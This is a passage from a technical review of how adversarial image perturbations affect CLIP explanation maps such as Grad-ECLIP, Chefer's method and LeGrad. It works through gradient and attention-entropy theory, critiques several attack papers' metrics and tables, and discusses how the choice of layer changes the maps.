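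The theorems above are about gradients with respect to pixels. The main CLIP methods take the gradient inside the encoder and combine it with other quantities, so a perturbation has more than one way to reach the map. For the last layer with a single head, the earlier sections arrived at the form $H_i=\lambda_i(w\cdot v_i)$, with $\lambda_i$ for the spatial weight of patch $i$, $w$ for the channel weights and $v_i$ for the patch's value vector. To first order, and before clipping, the heat changes by

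$$\Delta H_i\approx\Delta\lambda_i\,(w\cdot v_i)+\lambda_i\,(\Delta w\cdot v_i)+\lambda_i\,(w\cdot\Delta v_i).$$

Different maps depend on different terms.

| Map, last layer | Spatial weight can change it | Channel weights can change it | Values can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | yes | no | no |
| MaskCLIP | no | no | yes |
| Gradient of attention alone | no | yes | yes |
| Chefer's method | yes (softmax) | yes | yes |
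| Grad-ECLIP | yes (rescaled) | yes | yes |

A map that an image change can affect through more routes isn't necessarily less stable, because the effects can cancel out or one factor can be much more sensitive than the others.

Each patch's **spatial weight** depends on other patches' scores, both with softmax and with Zhao and colleagues' rescaling. If one patch reaches a new highest query–key score, other patches lose weight even if their own scores haven't changed.

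Through the earlier layers, changing pixels in one corner can also alter the **values**, and so the heat, of a patch in another.

The **channel weights** change when the class token changes. How much they change depends on the curvature of the computation from the class token's attention output to the score. This computation consists of only one feed-forward network, the normalisations, a projection and the cosine.

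### The gradient of a cosine

Even if the feed-forward network and the normalisations were linear, the channel weights would still depend on the image. Let $F$ be the image embedding, $f=F/\lVert F\rVert$ its direction and $t$ the text embedding scaled to length one. The match score is $s=t\cdot F/\lVert F\rVert$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial F}=\frac{t}{\lVert F\rVert}-\frac{(t\cdot F)\,F}{\lVert F\rVert^3}=\frac{t-s f}{\lVert F\rVert}.$$

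If CLIP used the dot product $t\cdot F$ as its score, this gradient would be $t$ for every image. The cosine adds the term $-sf$, which changes whenever the image embedding changes direction. The length $\lVert F\rVert$ also changes, but it scales every patch equally, so rescaling the map removes its effect.

With a linear head, let $u_i$ be the value vector of patch $i$ after projection into the embedding space. Then

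$$w\cdot v_i=\frac{t\cdot u_i-s\,(f\cdot u_i)}{\lVert F\rVert}.$$

The first part measures how well the patch matches the text, much as MaskCLIP does. The second subtracts some of the patch's match with the image as a whole. Suppose $s=0.3$ and $\lVert F\rVert=1$, and two patches have text products $t\cdot u_i$ of 0.30 and 0.29 and image products $f\cdot u_i$ of 0.50 and 0.45. Without spatial weights, their heats are 0.150 and 0.155, so the second patch is brighter. If a perturbation turns $f$ so that the image products become 0.45 and 0.50, the heats become 0.165 and 0.140, and the first patch is brighter. The match score and both value vectors stay the same. If the two projected vectors have length one and a cosine of 0.2 between them, turning $f$ by about 5° is enough to cause this change.

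This example needs two nearly tied patches, because the cosine alone has only a mild effect. As long as $s$ stays below 0.71, rotating the image embedding by some angle rotates the direction of $t-sf$ by at most that angle. If the score stays constant, the direction rotates by $s/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times the angle, or about 0.31 times for $s=0.3$. Backpropagating through the projection to the attention output can increase this rotation somewhat. If an attack on a real CLIP model reverses the channel weights while the embedding rotates by a few degrees, the cause is probably in the feed-forward network or the normalisations.

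### Four patches under attack

The four-patch example from the section on Grad-ECLIP shows how much the map depends on the spatial weights. The query–key scores were 6, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a perturbation changes them to 4, 5, 1 and 0 and leaves $w\cdot v_i$ unchanged.

| Patch | Query–key score | $w\cdot v_i$ | Heat with softmax | Heat with rescaling | Heat without spatial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
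| 1 | 6 → 4 | 0.8 | 0.78 → 0.21 | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 → 5 | 0.5 | 0.009 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 → 1 | −0.4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 → 0 | 2.0 | 0.005 → 0.010 | 0 → 0 | 2.0 |

The peak of the softmax-weighted map moves from patch 1 to patch 2. In the rescaled map it stays on patch 1, and the map without spatial weights doesn't change. A paper would therefore report an attention shift for this image and attack only if it used the first of these three maps.

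The score patch 2 needs to become the brightest depends on the kind of spatial weight. With softmax, its score must exceed that of patch 1 by more than $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. With rescaling and a lowest score of zero, its score must be more than 1.6 times that of patch 1.

The softmax map is more accurate in this case. Patch 2's share of the class token's attention rises from 2% to 72%, so the class token now draws on a different patch. In a real encoder, this would also change the class token's output, and therefore $w$, unless the two patches had similar value vectors.

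The opposite can also happen. If, starting from the original scores, a perturbation raises $w\cdot v_2$ from 0.5 to 3 by changing only that patch's value vector, patch 2 has a heat of 1.0 with rescaled weights and overtakes patch 1. With softmax weights its heat is only 0.05, because the class token gives it less than 2% of its attention. The softmax-weighted sum over all patches rises by about 6%, so the rescaled map shows a shift even though the class token's input has hardly changed in the direction that affects the score.

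### Entropy and attention maps

The curvature argument doesn't apply to raw attention maps, which don't use gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) gives separate theories for gradient-based maps and raw attention maps.

For gradient maps they keep the input curvature as the governing quantity and ask how training affects it. Their first proposition compares a network trained by stochastic gradient descent at two constant learning rates. It states that, on average, the higher rate leads to a lower or roughly equal largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the image. The proposition assumes that training has nearly converged to a stable solution and that the loss has continuous second derivatives. The proof combines two earlier results:

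$$\mathbb E[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)]\le\frac{\mathbb E[\operatorname{tr}(G_\theta)]}{c}\le\frac{2}{c\,\eta}.$$

$G_x$ and $G_\theta$ are the dominant parts of the Hessians with respect to the image and the network's weights, respectively, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The number $c$ measures the strength of each layer's signal relative to its sensitivity to the image. A further assumption is that $c$ doesn't fall as $\eta$ rises. The right-hand inequality holds because large steps are unstable in sharply curved regions, so training can settle only where the curvature is low enough.

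The last step of the proof is weak because a higher learning rate lowers the upper bound on the input curvature, which doesn't guarantee that the curvature itself is lower. Mehrpanah and colleagues write that the gaps between the actual values and their upper bounds also shrink at higher learning rates, which works against the conclusion. They describe the result as a trend in expectation, which is the best way to read it.

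For attention maps, the governing quantity is entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A)=-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i .$$

It is zero if one patch gets everything and reaches $\ln 196\approx5.28$ if 196 patches get equal shares. Let $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ be the lowest entropy that a given attention layer can reach. The second proposition defines the layer's sensitivity as the largest possible distance between the original attention weights and any others allowed by this floor,

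$$R(A)=\max_{\mathrm{Ent}(B)>\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}}\lVert B-A\rVert_2 ,$$

and states that the sensitivity falls as the floor rises. The proof is short. A higher floor rules out some attention patterns and adds none, so the largest distance among those that remain can't grow. At the maximum entropy only the uniform pattern remains, and the sensitivity is zero. The argument assumes a fixed number of tokens, which holds for CLIP at a given resolution.

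In the four-patch example, the softmax weights move by a distance of 1.00. The greatest possible distance is 1.41, reached when all the attention moves from one patch to another.

$R$ covers every attention pattern above the floor, whether or not a small change to the pixels can produce it. A low floor therefore allows a large shift but doesn't imply that an attacker can cause one. Concentrated attention can even be harder to shift with small changes to the scores. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to its own query–key score is $a_i(1-a_i)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.026 for patch 1 in the unperturbed example. Raising patch 2's score from 2 to 3 would lower patch 1's attention by less than three percentage points.

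There is still reason to expect low entropy and fragility to go together. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhai and colleagues that the lower bound on attention entropy falls roughly exponentially as the query and key matrices grow. Larger matrices also make the query–key scores change more for a given change in the tokens. In the first attention layer of the models Mehrpanah and colleagues trained, sensitivity rose as attention became less uniform.

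They also show examples in which an attack makes nearly all the attention in the last layer of a ViT-B/16 collapse onto a single patch. After rescaling, such a map is one bright cell on a dark background. But attention in these models starts out almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.26 against a maximum they give as 5.27. In CLIP, attention is already concentrated on a few patches, so an attacker would probably have to move an existing peak instead of creating one. Because CLIP's attention entropy is low even on ordinary images, the lower bound on it must be at least as low, so the bound offers little protection.

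Among the gradient-based CLIP maps, both theories apply to Chefer's method because it multiplies attention weights by their gradient. The entropy bound doesn't apply to Grad-ECLIP, whose rescaled weights don't sum to one, or to a map that uses only the gradient.

### How far the theory carries over to CLIP

The inequalities are all upper limits, so low curvature guarantees a stable gradient. High curvature doesn't guarantee an unstable one, because a perturbation within the budget may barely move the image in the sharply curved directions. The limits can also be too loose to be useful. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues bounded the Hessian of a fully connected network by products of the norms of its weight matrices. For 12 layers with norms of 10 and activation functions whose first and second derivatives stay below 1, the bound exceeds $10^{24}$. It correctly suggests that smaller weights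 help, but it can't be used to predict how far the map of a particular image will move. It also doesn't cover attention, which multiplies tokens by each other.

The curvature of the constant-score surface is the relevant part of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, though Mehrpanah and colleagues treat this curvature and the Hessian as equivalent up to normalisation. If the gradient is very short, its direction can change a lot even when the Hessian is small, and rescaling the map then shows that change at full brightness. The cosine in CLIP doesn't cause this problem at typical scores, since the length of $t-sf$ is $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, or 0.95 at $s=0.3$, but a gradient can still shrink as it passes back through the network.

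None of the theoretical papers tests CLIP. Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups used convolutional networks. A 2020 follow-up also used one, trained on CIFAR-10, and found that weak random noise lowered the similarity of the maps much faster than it lowered accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested vision transformers, but trained them from scratch on small datasets, and their ordinary ViT-B/16 classified only 67% of images correctly on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Under their attack on plain gradient maps, the ViT-B/16 scored 0.11 and a ResNet-50 scored 0.61, with higher scores meaning less stable maps. On another dataset the order reversed, with a smaller transformer scoring 0.69 and a ResNet-34 scoring 0.27, so their results don't show that transformers are generally more or less fragile than convolutional networks.

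Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that the proposition about learning rates may fail for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. OpenAI trained CLIP with one of these, Adam, so the proposition gives no reason to expect CLIP's curvature to be low or high.

Researchers could test the theory on CLIP by recording the spatial weights $\lambda_i$, channel weights $w$ and values $v_i$ before and after an attack, then recomputing the map with only one of them changed. If the peak moves with the new spatial weights but not with the new values or channel weights, the shift comes from the query–key scores, and a different choice of $\lambda_i$ might remove it. If the new values alone move the peak, the perturbation has altered the patch tokens in earlier layers, and researchers could check the attention weights of those patches to see whether the change also reaches the class token.

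## What adversarial images do to the maps

### Attacks that change the label

Yu and colleagues support their claim of an attention shift with eight photographs that CLIP classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. In three of them, the heat moves off the animal's head. In a picture of a standard poodle, it moves to another object, and CLIP's new label is "swimming trunks". In two more photographs, it moves to the background. Yu and colleagues also write that the heat disappears in some cases.

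Yu and colleagues use eight pictures to show that such shifts occur, but they don't measure how often. They also don't show what random noise does to the maps, or what happens when an attack fails to change the label. They still train CLIP to keep its maps in place. Their encoder, ViT-B/32, divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, so a bright spot that moves by one patch moves a seventh of the way across the image.

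The maps that "disappear" are hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues don't specify how they normalise them. With the usual rescaling, every map keeps a bright spot, though the rest can look dark, for instance when one patch has a cosine of 0.40 with the text and the other 48 have about 0.20. With another method, a dark map may only mean that all the patches match the text less well than before, which would be unsurprising after an attack that lowers the image's match with its true label.

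Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, measured how much adversarial perturbations change Grad-CAM maps, though for convolutional networks that recognise faces. They computed the perturbations on ResNet50, with a single step along the sign of the gradient, and applied them to five networks. They compared the maps before and after by structural similarity (SSIM). The table gives results for two of the networks, with the paper's dissimilarity scores converted back to SSIM.

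| Perturbation size | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 SSIM | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1 | 91.9% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 91.9% | 0.74 | 91.6% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 88.5% | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.77 |
| 0.075 | 78.0% | 0.46 | 89.9% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 70.6% | 0.42 | 89.9% | 0.75 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that this dissimilarity is why the networks fail, but their results suggest otherwise, because the maps change under attack whether or not the label does. At the smallest perturbation, ResNet50's maps had already undergone 44% of the change seen at the largest, yet its accuracy had risen slightly. VGG16's maps had lost a fifth of their similarity by that point, while its accuracy hardly changed at any perturbation size. Without a comparison with random noise, we can't tell how much of the change in the maps is specific to attacks.

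### Attention pictures as evidence

Papers on attacks and defences often include a few attention maps to explain why a method works. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) use attention rollout, with and without gradients, to visualise attacks on three vision transformers that classify images. They argue that the attention region differs between adversarial and normal images, and build a detector for adversarial images. Its AUC exceeds 0.95 for each of six attacks, meaning it ranks a random adversarial image above a random clean one more than 95% of the time.

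This result is weaker evidence for attention shifts than it appears, because the detector is a single linear layer that takes the encoder's features as input and never receives a heat map. An attack can't change the label without changing the features that the classifier uses, so such a detector could succeed even if every map stayed the same. Plain rollout also ignores the target class, as Wu and colleagues note, so a change in a rollout map can't show that the evidence for a particular label has moved.

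In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) plot the class token's attention before and after a 50-step attack on the image encoder of a larger vision-language model. They write that the model gradually shifts its focus to background elements or distracting objects. But their plot shows only raw attention weights from a middle layer, which may have little effect on the output. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) also shows attention maps at several attack strengths, to illustrate a method for making the maps steadier.

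The evidence is stronger for attacks that change only one small part of the image. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) shows, with both rollout maps and measurements, that adversarial patches draw the attention of DeiT, a vision transformer classifier. The gradient maps of a ResNet, a convolutional network, stay similar under the same kind of attack.

If an adversarial patch changes the model's label for an image, the patch must be responsible, because everything outside it is unchanged. A heat map that moves to the patch is therefore correct. Researchers don't know where the heat should go when a perturbation covers the whole image. Heat on the background could mean that the model now relies on the background, or that the map has become unreliable.

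### Which text is the map for?

After an attack has changed the label, a researcher can map the true label or the one that CLIP now predicts. Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a bench, with match scores of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.27 for "bench". An attack raises the score for "bench" to 0.29 and leaves the score for "dog" alone. Suppose also that the perturbation changes neither map:

| | Map for "dog" | Map for "bench" |
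|---|---|---|
| Original image | heat on the dog | heat on the bench |
| Attacked image | heat on the dog | heat on the bench |

Mapping the predicted label each time means comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one. The heat moves from the dog to the bench entirely because the text changed. Isolating the perturbation's effect requires comparing cells within one column.

Yu and colleagues appear to do this. They state in a footnote to their section on training that they compute maps only for the text of the true label, and they probably did the same for the pictures. That choice has its own problem, because a successful attack usually lowers the true label's score, and that alone can change a gradient-based map. The gradient of the cosine subtracts part of each patch's match with the whole image, and the size of that part depends on the score. In the previous section's example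 with two nearly tied patches, the heats at a score of 0.3 were 0.150 and 0.155. If the score falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, they become 0.250 and 0.245, which makes the first patch brighter instead of the second.

When an attack changes CLIP's label from "dog" to "bench", the map for "dog" still shows which patches would push the embedding towards "dog", but it doesn't explain why "bench" now scores higher. Differentiating the gap between the two scores, $S_{\text{bench}}-S_{\text{dog}}$, is better suited to that. With a method that is linear in the gradient, such as Grad-ECLIP, the result before clipping and rescaling is the map for "bench" minus the map for "dog".

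Another option is to explain the log-probability of a label, as Mehrpanah and colleagues do for image classifiers. In CLIP, with the usual factor of 100, its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p_y=100\Big(\nabla S_y-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla S_j\Big).$$

A heat map based on the gradient of a label's probability also depends on the competing labels, and an attack can change which labels those are. If CLIP gives the clean image a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf", the map for "dog" contrasts dog with wolf. If the attacked image gets 0.9 for "bench" and 0.1 for "dog", the map for "dog" contrasts dog with bench. The two maps can differ greatly even if the gradient of each label's score has not changed.

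Brama and Grinshpoun (2020), in *Heat and Blur*, show how much the choice of map can matter for one attacked image. They explained the outputs of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. With a variant that separates the evidence for different classes, they mapped the wrong label the attack had produced. In three examples, the maps resembled objects of the wrong class, even though that class had little in common with the true one.

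They then used the basic form of the method and kept only the pixels with the largest absolute values, about 5% of the image. These pixels lay on the true object before and after an attack, whichever label was mapped. So the class-specific maps suggest that the network's attention has moved to features of another class, while the absolute-value maps show hardly any movement.

Brama and Grinshpoun infer that an attacked network still holds information about the true object and merely weights it differently. But earlier work they cite found that the basic method marks prominent edges whatever the class, so its maps may be stable only because they respond to little else. Still, the marked pixels could help the network recover the true class. In one example, the network took a Rhodesian ridgeback for an Egyptian cat. When Brama and Grinshpoun blurred the attacked image and restored only the marked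 pixels, the network recognised the ridgeback again.

### Attacks that leave the label unchanged

If an attack leaves a correct label unchanged, the true and predicted labels are the same, so the heat map doesn't depend on which one is used. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Narges Babadi and Hadis Karimipour, describes such an attack on CLIP, called X-Shift. It tries to move the heat to patches that match text the attacker chooses. In one example, CLIP still labels a picture "bench", but the heat moves away from the bench.

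All their measurements use patch–text similarity maps. The table gives the results for three datasets. The column after the top-k overlap converts that overlap to the share of top patches the map kept. The last column compares the image embeddings before and after the perturbation.

| Dataset | Encoder | Top-k overlap | Top patches kept | Cosine between image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.487 | 65% | 0.805 |
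| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 0.450 | 62% | 0.807 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 0.551 | 71% | 0.948 |
| Flickr30k | ViT-B/16 | 0.841 | 91% | 0.935 |
| Flickr30k | ViT-B/32 | 0.867 | 93% | 0.974 |
| Flickr30k | ViT-L/14 | 0.727 | 84% | 0.933 |
| COCO | ViT-B/16 | 0.611 | 76% | 0.977 |
| COCO | ViT-B/32 | 0.556 | 71% | 0.953 |
| COCO | ViT-L/14 | 0.583 | 74% | 0.962 |

On ImageNet the maps lost about a third of their top patches. On Flickr30k they lost between 7% and 16%, which hardly fits Babadi and Karimipour's claim that the attack consistently manipulates the maps in all settings. The paper doesn't report $k$ for these results or the overlap under random noise, so noise alone may cause losses as large as those on Flickr30k.

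Babadi and Karimipour also leave unclear which text the overlap numbers refer to. They define the overlap on the similarity map "for a target concept", and elsewhere in the paper the target is the attacker's text. If they mean the same thing here, an overlap of 0.45 shows only that the map for "ground" changed, not that the map for "bench" moved from the bench to the ground, which their pictures are supposed to illustrate.

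### One attack, three measures

In a second experiment, Babadi and Karimipour report several measures for each attack. When they attacked ViT-B/16 and computed the maps from the same encoder, the top-k overlap was 0.44, the rank correlation 0.78 and the soft overlap 0.99. They also tried the perturbations on other encoders, where the effects were mostly weaker.

The soft overlap can be ignored because it depends heavily on the softmax temperature, which they don't report. CLIP's cosines often differ by only a few hundredths between patches. Suppose half the patches have cosines 0.02 higher than the other half, and an attack swaps the two halves' values. Every hot patch is now cold, yet at a temperature of 1 their version of the soft overlap is 0.98.

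By the other two measures, the map kept about 61% of its top patches and largely preserved the overall patch order. Together, these results suggest that the attack reordered the patches near the top of the ranking but left the map's broad shape recognisable. The change looks larger in the pictures, where the heat moves off the object.

Babadi and Karimipour also report an earth mover's distance, but they compute it on flattened maps. Flattening discards the two-dimensional grid, so the distance doesn't measure how far the heat moved across the image.

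The paper's summary of this experiment doesn't match its table. According to the summary, attacks on an encoder's own maps gave overlaps of 0.44 to 0.47 and left the image embeddings with cosine similarities above 0.94. The table has an overlap of 0.575 for ViT-B/32, and cosine similarities of 0.928 for ViT-B/32 and 0.763 for ViT-B/16.

### Did the model's output stay the same?

Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can separate CLIP's explanations from its decisions. This could happen simply because the final patch outputs of a class-token model don't enter the match score. An attacker who changed those outputs, and nothing that reaches the class token, would change the similarity map without affecting anything CLIP uses. That would show a weakness of similarity maps but reveal little about gradient-based maps, which are computed from the score.

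The attack on ViT-B/16 rotated the image embedding by about 40° (a cosine of 0.763) without changing the top label. On ImageNet, the average cosines for both ViT-B models correspond to about 36°. CLIP's output therefore changed considerably in these experiments, but in directions that didn't alter the ranking of the top labels.

The overlap in top patches also seems to shrink as the embedding moves further. On Flickr30k and COCO, the encoder whose embedding moved most lost the most top patches, and the one whose embedding moved least lost the fewest. The same holds on ImageNet except for the two ViT-B models, whose cosines differ by only 0.002. Nine averages can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the changed maps may partly reflect a real change in what the encoder computes.

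Babadi and Karimipour also report the largest change in any label's probability as evidence that the predictions are stable. It never exceeds 0.004 in the table for the three datasets. These probabilities probably leave out CLIP's usual factor of 100, since their formula for preserving the prediction omits it. The results for ordinary attacks also suggest this. In one test, a standard attack changed the label, but no probability moved by more than 0.0061. With the factor of 100, this could happen only if the original and new labels had been almost tied.

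Without the factor, all labels have similar probabilities, and even a large change in cosine has little effect on them. With 80 labels, for example, each probability starts near 0.0125, and a change of 0.0003 in it corresponds to a change in cosine of about 0.024. With CLIP's usual factor, that change in cosine would multiply a label's odds by about 11. The probabilities therefore don't show that the model's confidence was stable, though the label may well have stayed the same.

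### The ablation and the comparison with ordinary attacks

Babadi and Karimipour ran their attack with some parts removed to show that each part is necessary, but their text and table for this test contradict each other.

| Version of the attack | Top-k overlap (lower means a larger shift) | Similarity to the attacker's text | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.786 | 0.2406 | 0.000066 |
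| Only the part that moves the map | 0.818 | 0.2405 | 0.000060 |
| Without that part | 0.724 | 0.2364 | 0.000540 |

According to the paper's text, the version with only the map-moving part shifted the map most, and the version without it barely changed the map, but the paper's own measure shows the opposite. Also according to the text, removing the terms that protect the prediction raised the change in probability ninefold, but in the table the high value belongs to the version that kept those terms.

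This may be because the version without the main map-moving part still includes a second term that acts on the patches. That term pushes each patch to match the attacker's text better than it matches any other label, so it could shift the map too. Swapped labels on the last two rows may be a weaker explanation. Switching them back would fix most of the problem, but then the version that aims only at the attacker's text would be the least similar to that text. Either way, the ablation doesn't show what causes the effect. The complete attack was also weak in this test, as the map kept 88% of its top patches.

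The comparison with ordinary attacks is meant to show that those attacks don't produce the same kind of shift. Babadi and Karimipour ran two standard attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. They ran each in a targeted version, which aims at a chosen wrong label, and an untargeted one. The overlaps look like results from one image per encoder, because every value for ViT-B/32 is one that two sets of nine patches can produce, every value for ViT-L/14 fits two sets of 49, and the entries for a changed label are all 0 or 1. On that reading, the results are as follows.

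| Attack | Budget | Label changed | Top patches kept, ViT-L/14 (of 49) | Top patches kept, ViT-B/32 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, targeted | 128/255 | yes | 15 | 5 |
| FGSM, untargeted | 128/255 | yes | 16 | 1 |
| PGD, targeted | 128/255 | yes | 13 | 2 |
| PGD, untargeted | 128/255 | yes | 15 | 1 |
| X-Shift | 4/255 | no | 18 | 6 |

All four ordinary attacks moved the map further than X-Shift did. The paper's abstract says that such attacks fail to reproduce the shift even with much larger perturbations, but this is true only in that they also changed the label. On ViT-L/14 the difference in map movement is small, even though X-Shift's perturbation budget is 32 times smaller.

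A budget of 128/255 lets an attack change every colour value by up to half its range, which anyone would notice. Fooling CLIP doesn't require a budget that large. When Yu and colleagues tested the original CLIP with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, a budget of 1/255 was enough to reduce its average accuracy over 16 datasets to 0.09%. Babadi and Karimipour could have run the ordinary attacks at 4/255, alongside random noise of the same size. Without those runs, we don't know whether an attack aimed at the map changes it more than an equally large attack aimed at the label.

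### Gradient-based maps under attack

Babadi and Karimipour write that the effect of their attack carries over to other kinds of heat map, but they give only pictures as evidence. These include maps from RISE, Score-CAM (which weights each feature map by how much it raises the score when used as a mask), and a method they call "gradient-based explanation (GAE)". GAE is usually Chefer's method, but Babadi and Karimipour describe all three methods as designed for convolutional networks, so it isn't certain which method they ran as GAE.

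They also describe these maps as diffuse and low-quality on clean images. That makes a visible change hard to interpret, particularly for RISE, whose maps before and after a perturbation agreed no better than chance in Calixto's thesis.

That thesis remains the best source of numbers for Grad-ECLIP and Chefer's method under perturbation, but it doesn't cover LeGrad. Sensitivity can vary widely between methods. On a ViT-B/16 image classifier, *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports sensitivity scores from 0.090 for rollout, whose maps are almost flat, to 17.18 for Grad-CAM++.

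Calixto's perturbations don't target the heat map, so if the measurements are sound, the changes they show are a lower bound on how much an attacker could change these maps with the same budget. An attack that directly targets a Grad-ECLIP, LeGrad or Chefer map could show how much further the map can change while the match score and image embedding stay nearly constant.

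## How the choice of layer changes the map

Researchers have to choose which encoder layers to compute a gradient-based map from before they can measure how far an attack moves it. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and each can give a different map. Researchers have chosen different layers, sometimes for the same method on the same architecture.

| Map | Layers used | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, image encoder | last | most faithful in tests on COCO |
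| Grad-ECLIP, text encoder | last eight | most faithful in tests on COCO |
| Grad-CAM, Zhao and colleagues | penultimate | patch tokens have no gradient at the last layer |
| Grad-CAM, Bousselham and colleagues | layer 8 of ViT-B/16 | gave the best results |
| LeGrad | all, averaged | the best single layer differs between models |

Grad-CAM beat raw attention in the pixel-removal tests by Zhao and colleagues but lost to it in those by Bousselham and colleagues, who used a different Grad-CAM setting, with the best layer they could find. The layer may not explain the opposite results, because the two groups also removed pixels differently. Still, a claim that Grad-CAM works well or badly on CLIP means little without knowing which layer was used.

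The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different encoders. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through ViT-B/16 but one-third of the way through ViT-L/14.

### Adding layers

Grad-ECLIP can add up the maps of several layers, and it can score text words as well as image patches. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers for both images and text. The table gives insertion-minus-deletion scores for finding COCO images from captions. The image and text columns aren't comparable, because the image scores come from removing and adding pixels and the text scores come from removing and adding words.

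| Layers, counting back from the last | Image map | Text map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
| 6 | not tested | 0.028 |
| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |
| 10 | −0.141 | 0.028 |
| 12 | −0.146 | 0.012 |

Adding the penultimate layer barely lowers the image map's score, but with four layers the score falls below zero. With eight, it is far below that of every rival method on the same test, the lowest being Grad-CAM at −0.069. The extra layers therefore seem to do more than blur the map, and probably highlight pixels that CLIP doesn't need. If Zhao and colleagues also used a single attention head in the lower layers, as Grad-ECLIP does in the last layer, that change to the encoder could be part of the cause.

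The text map improves up to eight layers, although six do almost as well. Both columns use the same formula and match score, so the right number of layers depends on the encoder as well as the method.

Bousselham and colleagues ran a similar test on LeGrad with three sizes of OpenCLIP model. When they removed the least important pixels first, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers in the map, while the larger ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 gained from more. On OpenImages, which tests how well the map locates labelled objects, all three sizes gained from additional layers until the improvement levelled off. The best number of layers for ViT-B/16 therefore depends on whether the map is meant to be faithful or to cover the object.

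They attribute this to larger models gathering information into the class token over more layers. That is plausible, but model size doesn't predict the benefit of using more layers very well. In a separate comparison, they computed LeGrad's scores from either every layer's tokens or only the last layer's. When the least important pixels were removed first, using every layer raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 54.5% on ViT-L/14, but only from 59.6% to 61.7% on the larger ViT-H/14.

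Averaging Grad-CAM over layers barely helped, and Bousselham and colleagues suspect this is because activations have different ranges in different layers, which lets some layers dominate the average. They write that LeGrad avoids this problem by using only gradients, but their own measurements show that gradients also differ in size between layers.

### One architecture, three layer profiles

Bousselham and colleagues computed LeGrad's map separately for each layer, using Pascal VOC photographs with outlined objects. They averaged the gradient inside the object's outline to get one number per layer, then rescaled the numbers so that the strongest layer got 1 and the weakest 0. They did this for several ViT-L/14 models trained with the same objective on different data.

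| Training data | Strongest layer | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original data | last | |
| LAION-400M, a public collection of web images | last | middle layers count for more |
| MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's selection | penultimate | |

How much each layer contributes also depends on the text. For most objects the strongest layers are near the end, but for "person" the middle layers matter more in every model Bousselham and colleagues tried. They guess that people are so common in the training data that the encoder recognises them early.

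The profiles cover only the gradient inside the outline, so a layer with large gradients everywhere would rank high even if it didn't distinguish the object from the background. The rescaling hides how far ahead the strongest layer is. A weak early layer may still hold information about the object in a form that doesn't yet resemble the text embedding.

A last-layer map does not measure the same thing in two encoders. The last layer has the strongest signal in the OpenAI model but not in the MetaCLIP model. If the MetaCLIP map turned out to be less stable, the cause could be a weaker signal in that layer, which rescaling would amplify to full brightness.

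Averaging over all layers doesn't remove the difference. Even if two encoders produce the same pattern in each of their last two layers, their averaged maps can differ if one has strong gradients in the last layer and the other in the penultimate layer.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the penultimate layer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pattern in the last layer | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Encoder A: 0.3 × penultimate + 1 × last | 0.70 | 1.15 |
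| Encoder B: 1 × penultimate + 0.3 × last | 1.12 | 0.80 |

The brightest patch in the averaged map differs between encoders even though their single-layer maps agree. A perturbation could have the same effect inside one encoder by shrinking the gradients of the last layer relative to those of the layer before it. The averaged map would then show an attention shift that appears in no single layer's map. Rescaling each layer before averaging would prevent this but would also give a layer with almost no signal as much weight as the strongest.

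### High-norm tokens in the later layers

In the later layers of many vision transformers, a few patch token vectors grow much longer than the rest and attract a large share of the attention. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, described these high-norm tokens, mostly in DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without text. In its largest version, about 2% of the patch tokens were roughly ten times as long as the others. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

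Darcet and colleagues then tested what these tokens contain. A linear classifier correctly identified a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were better for identifying the content of the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, a classifier given one randomly chosen token named the right aircraft type 79.1% of the time if the token was high-norm and 17.1% if it was normal. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network finds patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store facts about the whole image.

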